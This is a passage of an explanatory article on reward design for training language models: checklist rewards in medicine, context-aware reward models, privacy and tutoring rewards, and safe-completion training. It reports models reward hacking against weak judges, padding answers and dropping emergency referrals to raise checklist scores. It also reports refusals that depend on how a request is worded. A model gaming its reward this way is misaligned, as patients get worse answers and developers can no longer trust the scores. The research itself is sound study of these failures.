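| Omits the risks of correcting too fast | −1 |

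An answer that says only "give about 150 mEq over four hours" meets one criterion and scores 5/22 ≈ 0.23. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's figures correctly and recommends all 780 mEq without a warning would score (5 + 3 − 1)/22 ≈ 0.32, although that is five times the safe dose.

### HealthBench and the first gains

HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues released in 2025, uses checklists to test models. Gunjal and colleagues describe it as 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 clinician-written criteria, nearly ten per conversation. A model's score is the formula above, averaged across conversations, with penalties counted only in the numerator.

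How penalties are handled has a large effect on the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) scored one untrained model's HealthBench answers at 0.21 with the standard formula. The same answers scored 0.47 when avoiding a fault earned points.

Gunjal and colleagues used checklists to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the checklists for about 20,000 medical questions, based on reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini used them to judge the model's answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10, given without a checklist. The best checklist method achieved a relative gain of up to 31 per cent over that copy on HealthBench. A similar experiment in science gave a relative gain of up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

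In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The clinicians' checklist | 34.8% |

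Checklists written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise. In the best method, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single rating, rather than using the weighted sum.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have an answer key, but it is much smaller.

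### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues also work, measured how much a model gains from a judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice in each of two fields, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

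| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in undeserved credit. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then fell to 0.28. The model trained with the stronger judge ended at 0.32.

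Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. For example, a judge might give full credit for "tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and explains why" to an answer with no explanation. In another 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a claim that was related but different, or merely on the right topic.

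The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, looked much better in a test on ordinary answers. Medical experts had marked about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with them, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 80 to 81 for the three checking models. Those answers came from older models that had not trained against either judge. A small difference in accuracy can therefore matter a lot in training, because training reinforces answers that the judge mistakenly rewards.

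The training reward kept rising under the weaker judge, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a check that needs no other judge. The developer has the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the checklist. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checking models gave their highest scores.

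### Dropping criteria at random

If the checklist never changes, a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each step and calculated the reward from the rest. They scored all the answers to a question at that step with the same shortened checklist, so the scores remained comparable.

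They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the models' answers to new questions from a hard part of HealthBench and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows scores averaged over training steps 400 to 600.

| Parameters | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
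| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs. The largest medical gain, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, disappeared when the researchers repeated that run and got a score of 23.1. The science gains are larger and more consistent.

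Dropout mainly slowed the decline in scores after their peak. In medicine, the largest model peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria missing. Stopping training at the peak would have worked about as well, but a developer would need a way to find it, and Yang and colleagues say their better judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Overlapping criteria weaken the method. One checklist in the medical training data has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get a certain elbow injury. Several repeat the same age range. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and another requires a brief answer. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria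 and removing each group as a block, so that the shared reward would disappear half the time. In all six comparisons they report, this scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing criteria separately. However, only one comparison had two runs of each method, and in the other pair of runs, removing criteria separately scored higher.

### When the checklist leaves things out

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria on the list. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. When the three checking models used the checklist, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent.

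Training raised completeness by 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered conciseness by 2.9, relevance by 1.1, factual correctness by 0.9 and overall quality by 1.0. Answers became nearly three times as long. The checklists encouraged longer answers because about 90 per cent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but nobody can anticipate every way it might mislead a patient.

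The loss may have been exaggerated because judges working without a checklist had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. On HealthBench's questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers ran each training set-up only once and describe the link between the checklists' content and the longer answers as a correlation.

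### What a weighted sum pays for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a different explanation, which is that adding up the criteria penalises a serious omission too little. Suppose the clinic's checklist for the woman with the sudden, severe headache gives a weight of 10 to telling her to get emergency care, and a weight of 5 to each of eight easy items, such as drinking water and keeping a headache diary. The weights add up to 50. An answer that tells her to get emergency care and includes two easy items scores (10 + 10)/50 = 0.4. An answer that includes six easy items but doesn't mention emergency care scores 30/50 = 0.6, so training favours the more dangerous answer.

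The same thing can happen gradually. With a weighted sum, raising the chance of including an easy item that takes no judgment, such as a reminder to drink water, by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the average reward, however poor the rest of the answer is. The same increase for a correct referral adds 0.02, but a small model may not have the judgment to recognise an emergency.

The researchers tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, three times for each reward. They graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar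 fall in appropriateness.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not a clinician, graded these answers, and language models also judged the results of Gunjal, Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues. On answers that physicians had already marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the average physician's 0.65. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave lower scores, but its scores for appropriateness also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. The models trained in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold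 for the largest systems.

### Groups that count only when complete

ProRubric, the proposed fix, sorts a checklist into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the headache example, the clinic might put the referral and two easy items in one group, worth 20, and the other six easy items in a second group, worth 30. The first answer keeps its score of 0.4 if its two easy items are the ones grouped with the referral. If the second answer's six items are split between the groups, it completes neither and gets 0.

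But if those six items make up the second group, the answer still wins with a score of 30/50 = 0.6. Putting all nine criteria in one group would prevent this, but both answers would then score 0 and training would have no basis for favoring either. The clinic could instead give 0 to any answer without the referral and use the ordinary sum for the rest. The answer with the referral would then score 0.4 and the other would score 0. The experiments didn't include this rule.

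The loophole appears in the paper's example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four weighted groups: recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), the tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that completed the other three groups but didn't send the patient for urgent care would score 174/233 ≈ 0.75.

ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. If an answer meets the failure condition, for example by presenting the situation as non-urgent, it gets none of the group's points, however good the rest of the answer is.

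### Editing answers to see what the reward pays for

A developer can look for bad incentives before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited them in several ways, and measured the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
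| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase should not change the reward, so changes of about a point mean little. With the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by no more than that, while naming an item raised it by 7.3 points. A model could therefore drop the advice, mention an extra item and still score higher. Failure clauses heavily penalized the needless test, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 2.2 points, the same amount that naming an item raised it on average.

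This test needs only some edited answers and a judge, far less than a training run requires. It also suggested that groups would reduce the problem without removing it, and this happened in training.

### Which changes helped

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The drift penalty is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

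| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Groups with failure clauses, drift penalty of 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
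| One rating for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Changing the weights didn't help either. In the headache example, tripling the referral's weight would give the right answer the higher score, 40/70 against 30/70, but a model can close the gap by meeting more easy items.

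Grouping the criteria improved both scores, and so did giving the whole checklist a single rating. Allowing partial credit within each group gave almost the same result (36.3 for appropriateness), so the all-or-nothing rule probably doesn't explain the improvement. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately. A single rating is the simplest to set up, but a developer can't tell from it which part of an answer failed.

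None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Completing another group still earns points, and the model trained with groups and failure clauses wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness, but its short, cautious answers left out much of what the checklists required.

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. Its results support both explanations. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2. Combining that criterion with groups and failure clauses raised appropriateness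 to 43.1, recovering about 60 per cent of the loss. However, the added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so part of its benefit may come from training on something very similar to the test.

Copying good answers worked better than any of these rewards. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by checklist score. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and its coverage was about the same as that of the model trained with groups and failure clauses. Choosing the best of six optimizes for the checklist score much less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and the copied answers may have been good to begin with. However, the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while the model trained with ProRubric lost almost none.

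The weighted sum did less harm in other fields. On general criteria for appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers don't know why. On ResearchQA, it scored slightly higher than groups with failure clauses, 62.9 against 61.1, because answers there earn points for surveying the evidence broadly.

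## Rewards that depend on the setting

The weighted checklists made medical answers worse but improved writing answers, so a developer can't use the same reward in every setting. To build a reward that takes the setting as an input, the developer needs a standard for each setting and a way to tell which setting applies.

### Preferences and roles

The usual standard is what people prefer, which developers learn from raters' choices between replies. This is practical because raters can read the user's message and allow for the setting, so nobody has to write down the norms of every workplace.

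In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each AI system should be aligned with the norms of its social role rather than with people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. Their reasons are that preferences change with time and setting, and that people can't always trade their values off on a single scale. Joel Leibo and his colleagues draw on psychology in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) to argue that people often decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, and that communities uphold these norms through approval and disapproval. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers may be wrong for one that handles customers' complaints.

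Suppose 70 of 100 patients with colds prefer a reply that promises antibiotics. A reward based on their choices favours that reply, but the clinic's norms forbid it because antibiotics don't cure colds. A defender of preferences could say that the clinic asked the wrong question, since most of these patients would want it to follow its norms. But this defence concedes that preferences between replies are not enough, and relies instead on judgments about how someone in a role should behave.

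A weakness of role-based norms is that someone has to settle them. Doctors, patients and insurers may disagree about what a clinic's assistant owes each of them, and negotiation is easier to recommend than to quantify. In practice, developers have taken the norms from user profiles, legal texts, company policies and other language models.

### Reward models that read the setting

When two people compare the same pair of replies, they agree on which is better only about 65 per cent of the time. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is partly because raters imagine different settings. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

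Ordinary reward models combine these imagined settings in something like a vote. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who ask a question are patients, for whom a plain reply is better by 2 points, and 40 per cent are doctors, for whom a technical reply is better by 6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who imagine a patient choose the plain reply 88 per cent of the time, and those who imagine a doctor almost never choose it. The plain reply wins 53 per cent of comparisons overall, even though the technical reply is better on average by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. A reward model given the asker's role could favour the right reply for each group.

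Pitis and colleagues therefore split the task into identifying the setting and judging the replies in it. Let Δ be the true difference in usefulness between two replies, c the true setting and ĉ the setting that the model assumes. Hats mark the model's estimates. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if given the correct setting, and the second is the effect of inferring the wrong setting. For the woman with the sudden headache, the reply that sends her to emergency care was more useful than the long one by 0.7. Suppose a reward model would estimate this difference as 0.6 if the message were labeled urgent, but it classifies the message as routine and estimates −0.7. The terms are 0.1 and 1.3, so nearly all the error comes from inferring the wrong setting, and more ratings of replies would hardly help.

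To train models to take the setting into account, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Each pair has one request, two replies and two settings that reverse which reply is better. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. A model that ignores the setting gets half of the examples right. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model partly on such examples. Another research group wrote the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) in the last column.

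| Reward model | Setting given as a short criterion | Setting given as a scenario | Setting given as a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral, after training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The last column is the fairest test, because the examples in the other two resemble the training data and were designed to be easy to judge once the setting is known.

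Some models barely adjust to the setting. When the researchers said they wanted bad examples and that poor replies should get higher ratings, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still matched the usual preferences 86.5 per cent of the time on one dataset. GPT-4 Turbo matched them 30.9 per cent of the time, which is much closer to following the instruction.

Guessing an unstated setting is harder than using a stated one. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained model agreed with users 77.2 per cent of the time without a setting and 78.1 per cent with one that GPT-4 had guessed. Agreement rose to 90.9 per cent when GPT-4 could see the vote before describing the setting, but a deployed system can't see the vote first. It could more realistically infer the setting from a user's past choices. In a test with five invented users, GPT-4 wrote a profile of each from 32 of their choices, which raised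 the trained model's agreement with them from 52.8 to 76.2 per cent. The true profiles raised it to 80.3 per cent.

Models may also struggle to use a long user profile. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 profiles from answers to the World Values Survey and style preferences, such as for a warm or cold tone. Each full profile had about 200 statements on values and four on style. Given the full profile, the best of six models was less than 75 per cent accurate at picking the reply that suited the user. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given just those statements. The lower accuracy with full profiles still suggests that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements.

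When one reply matched a user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. Shortening the profile to four statements of each kind didn't remove this bias. A clinic that gave a reward model each patient's whole record might therefore reward replies that are as brief as the patient likes but ignore the fact that she takes a blood thinner. It would do better to select the few relevant facts first. Omitting the profile also introduces bias, since without one the models tended to favour secular values and, in most cases, long answers.

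### When the documents are the setting

An AI assistant for lawyers may need to answer only from the documents it has found. "The accused was sentenced to five years" is then a good answer only if one of those documents supports it. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

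They took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and paired each with six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the passage that supports the answer and three did not. Four language models answered every version, and another model labelled the 2,400 responses. When the supporting passage was present, any attempted answer ranked above an abstention, and attempts were ranked by faithfulness to the passages, then correctness, then completeness. When it was missing, abstaining ranked above any answer. These rules produced 1,220 pairs of better and worse responses. Kalai and colleagues tell the model the penalty for an error, whereas here the model has to work out whether the evidence permits an answer.

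The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral-8B, scored the better response higher.

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs, from an existing dataset | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| Legal pairs with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped little because abstentions are short and answers are long. The training method scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token lowers the score. An abstention of 10 tokens averaging −1 each scores −10, while an answer of 100 tokens averaging −0.5 scores −50, so a model can seem to favor abstaining only because abstentions are shorter. The researchers rewrote the abstentions and bad answers to be as long as the good answers, but kept their faults.

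The trained model's accuracy on American housing law also rose, from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent. Before training, it had chosen "yes" for almost every question. Its accuracy on bar exam questions rose by 4.3 points, well within the margin of error, and two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test. Legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but none checked the labels on the responses. The study tested only how models score responses, so an assistant trained on these scores might still invent an answer.

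### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

Companies used to train chatbots to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily wording can change this decision. They asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same details about igniting a firework mixture from a distance. o3 answered the version that read like a physics exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan.

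Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores what the reply contains. The reward is

r = h × s,

where s measures how well the reply follows the safety policy and h how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars, and the chatbot could give one of three replies. These scores are invented.

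| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Overview of common methods and how to prevent them | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The overview scores highest with either averaging or multiplication. But the instructions score almost as high as a refusal with averaging and zero with multiplication, however helpful they are. Multiplication works like a rule that gives zero to any headache advice without an emergency referral.

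The researchers tested the method on two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
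| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. GPT-5's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

A language model also graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the new training raised the score on malicious requests by more than a point. This gain partly reflects the grading scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice at least 2. In the same-model comparison, replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour were also safe slightly less often. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach that keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but has the model explain its refusals and suggest alternatives.

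Scoring the reply also limits what a user can gain by lying about the setting. Suppose 99 of 100 people who say they are licensed firework technicians are telling the truth, and full details are worth 1 point to each of them. If a liar would do 10 points of harm, answering is worthwhile because its expected value is 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. If the harm would be 1,000 points, the expected value is about −9, so the 99 honest users don't get the details either. GPT-5 withheld the figures in the firework example and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A company can serve professionals better by confirming who they are outside the conversation, for instance through a hospital login, and telling the model separately from the user's text.

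### Sharing what the recipient should know

An AI assistant should share a patient's medical history with the clinic when booking her appointment, but not with her employer when explaining her absence. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means following norms like these for sharing information. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms under which it is shared.

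Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward. Each training task comes with a list A of details that it requires and a list D of details that the assistant should withhold. The reward is

R = (share of A included) − (share of D included),

or −1 if the response is in the wrong format. Suppose a booking requires a name, a preferred treatment and a referral, and the assistant should withhold the patient's salary and full insurance details. A message with all three required details and the salary scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. One with only two required details and nothing private scores 0.67. A message that shares everything scores 0, the same as an empty one.

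People have labelled few examples of this kind, so the researchers had GPT-4 generate about 700 and trained the models on 590 of them. They tested the models on new examples that also came from GPT-4.

| Model | No private details: before → after | All required details: before → after | Both: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
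| Llama, 8 billion | 61.9% → 79.7% | 64.3% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark in which assistants use tools such as email. The share of the smaller Qwen model's helpful actions that leaked something sensitive fell from 52.4 to 33.9 per cent, which is still far too high for a clinic. Simply instructing the model to reason about each detail before answering reduced it to 45.7 per cent.

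Changing the weights on the two halves of the reward had a modest effect. When required details counted four times as much as private ones, the model leaked in 38.5 per cent of PrivacyLens cases. With the weights reversed, it leaked in 32.3 per cent and was slightly less helpful. The reward is also based only on exact keyword matches, so a model could replace "heart disease" with "sees a cardiologist" without losing any reward.

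GPT-4 determined which details were private, so the training data reflect its version of the norms. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such norms vary, change and are partly subjective. For example, families and countries differ on whether a clinic may tell a husband when his wife's appointment is. More examples from GPT-4 would not settle this, but a clinic could write its own lists of which details are private, and a small organisation could manage training with 590 examples.

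Recipients can also misrepresent themselves or keep asking. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to get it. The holders shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with others who had no right to it. Lan and colleagues' reward scores one finished response, so it doesn't directly train a model to keep refusing over a long conversation.

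### Teaching without giving the answer away

An accountant wants a correct, complete answer from an assistant, but such an answer can harm a student's learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some students practised maths with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints, and some without AI.

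The standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. The students then took an exam without AI. Compared with those who had practised without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent lower and students who had used the hinting version scored about the same. A developer who used practice scores as the reward would have counted both chatbots as successes, though neither improved exam results. The hinting version also had the correct solutions in its instructions, so withholding answers wasn't the only difference between the two.

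A tutoring reward can combine the student's success with a penalty for giving the answer away:

R = S − λL,

where S is the student's chance of solving the problem after the conversation, L is the chance that the tutor reveals the answer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose S is 0.9 if the tutor solves the problem, 0.6 if it gives hints and 0.3 if it only says "keep trying". Solving always reveals the answer, hints reveal it by accident 10 per cent of the time, and encouragement never does.

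| Penalty weight λ | Solve it | Give hints | Only encourage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Solve it |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.30 | Solve it |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Give hints |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Give hints |
| 4 | −3.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Only encourage |

Hints earn a higher reward than solving the problem when 0.6 − 0.1λ > 0.9 − λ, which means λ > 1/3, and a higher reward than encouragement when λ < 3. A penalty below this range produces a tutor that gives away answers, and one above it produces a tutor that offers encouragement but no useful help, much like models that learn to abstain from every question.

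Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a reward of this type in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) to train a 7-billion-parameter tutor. They varied the weight to trade students' success against teaching quality. Language models played the students, which made thousands of practice conversations practical. However, a simulated student's success right after a conversation is weak evidence of what a teenager will remember in a month. A school could measure S by having students solve a new problem without help a week later, but this would produce far fewer scores to train on.

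The penalty should also depend on who is asking. A nurse who needs to check a dose should get the answer, so λ should be zero for her. A student may claim to be a teacher to get the answer, so a school account is again better evidence than the claim.

### What should stay the same

If a description of the setting can change a model's behaviour, people will try descriptions until they get the behaviour they want. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that safety behaviour should depend on the purpose of a request, not on its wording. They wrote a group of prompts for each request, with versions such as a multiple-choice question and a role-play, and counted how often a model handled the whole group correctly. On one safety test, GPT-5.2 handled 85 per cent of individual prompts correctly but only 26 per cent of groups.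 The group measure is strict, since a model that failed 15 per cent of prompts at random would get every prompt right in only 27 per cent of groups of eight.

If a model scores 0.9 on multiple-choice questions and 0.6 on open-ended ones, training with a penalty on the difference can close the gap by making the multiple-choice answers worse. To prevent this, the researchers used the versions that a program can check as an anchor. Their penalty is the squared gap between the open-ended score and the anchor's score, which the penalty treats as fixed, so it can change only the open-ended behaviour.

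They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with each penalty and tested it on prompts that they had constructed differently from the training prompts.

| Training | Safety prompts correct | Safety groups all correct | Moral groups all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.0% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Penalty on all differences | 62.3% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Anchored penalty | 88.2% | 60.8% | 47.8% |

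The anchor also helped when the researchers deliberately used a bad reward for open-ended prompts, giving full marks to any reply with a phrase such as "I am sorry". The ordinary model learned to use such phrases without becoming safer, while the anchored model still behaved safely according to a separate judge. But overall accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong, which the researchers attribute to the model ignoring relevant differences between prompts.

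A developer can combine this with training a reward model to reverse its preferences with the setting, though the two can look like opposites. The clinic could write some pairs of messages that differ in a fact that should change the reply, such as whether a headache came on within seconds or over an afternoon. Other pairs would differ only in framing, such as a request for another patient's records with and without a sad story, and the reply should stay the same.

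Statements such as "I'm a nurse" are hard to handle because they can be a fact about the setting or a way around a rule. The clinic could treat claims differently depending on what the assistant would do if it believed them. If a user says she is pregnant or 14 years old, the assistant can take her word and be more careful, since a false claim would usually do little harm. The clinic should confirm a claim before the assistant relies on it to release private records or dangerous details.

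## Payment terms and laws that shape the objective

A clinic can choose its own labels, thresholds and norms, but many organisations buy a finished system from a company with its own financial incentives. If the clinic pays its supplier for every message a nurse doesn't have to read, the supplier earns more by setting a high threshold for urgency, however well calibrated the model is. A better loss function won't help, because the supplier can use the more accurate probabilities to find more messages it can leave unread without anyone noticing.

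### Paying a vendor from the savings

In an invented example, an insurer hires a vendor to check requests for treatment and pays the vendor 10 per cent of the spending the insurer avoids. The average treatment costs $5,000, so the vendor earns an average of $500 for each denial that stands. Of 1,000 requests, 900 meet the insurer's rules and 100 don't.

If the vendor denies only the 100 bad requests, it earns $50,000. If it also denies 100 good ones, the approval rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Suppose 30 of the wrongly denied patients get the decision overturned, and the insurer takes back the vendor's payment for those denials. The other 70 denials stand, so the vendor earns an extra $35,000. Because taking back payments only returns the vendor to zero on the overturned cases, wrongful denials stay profitable, apart from handling costs, as long as some patients give up.

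Now add a penalty F for each overturned denial. The extra income is 70 × $500 − 30F, which reaches zero when F is about $1,167. More generally, if the vendor earns s per denial and a share q of wrongful denials is overturned, the gain disappears at

F = s(1 − q)/q.

| Wrongful denials overturned | Penalty at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 90% | $56 |
| 60% | $333 |
| 30% | $1,167 |
| 5% | $9,500 |
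| 1% | $49,500 |

The penalty has to be largest where patients rarely appeal. The insurer can raise q, the chance that a wrongful denial is discovered, by auditing a random sample of denials, because an audit can find errors that no patient has challenged.

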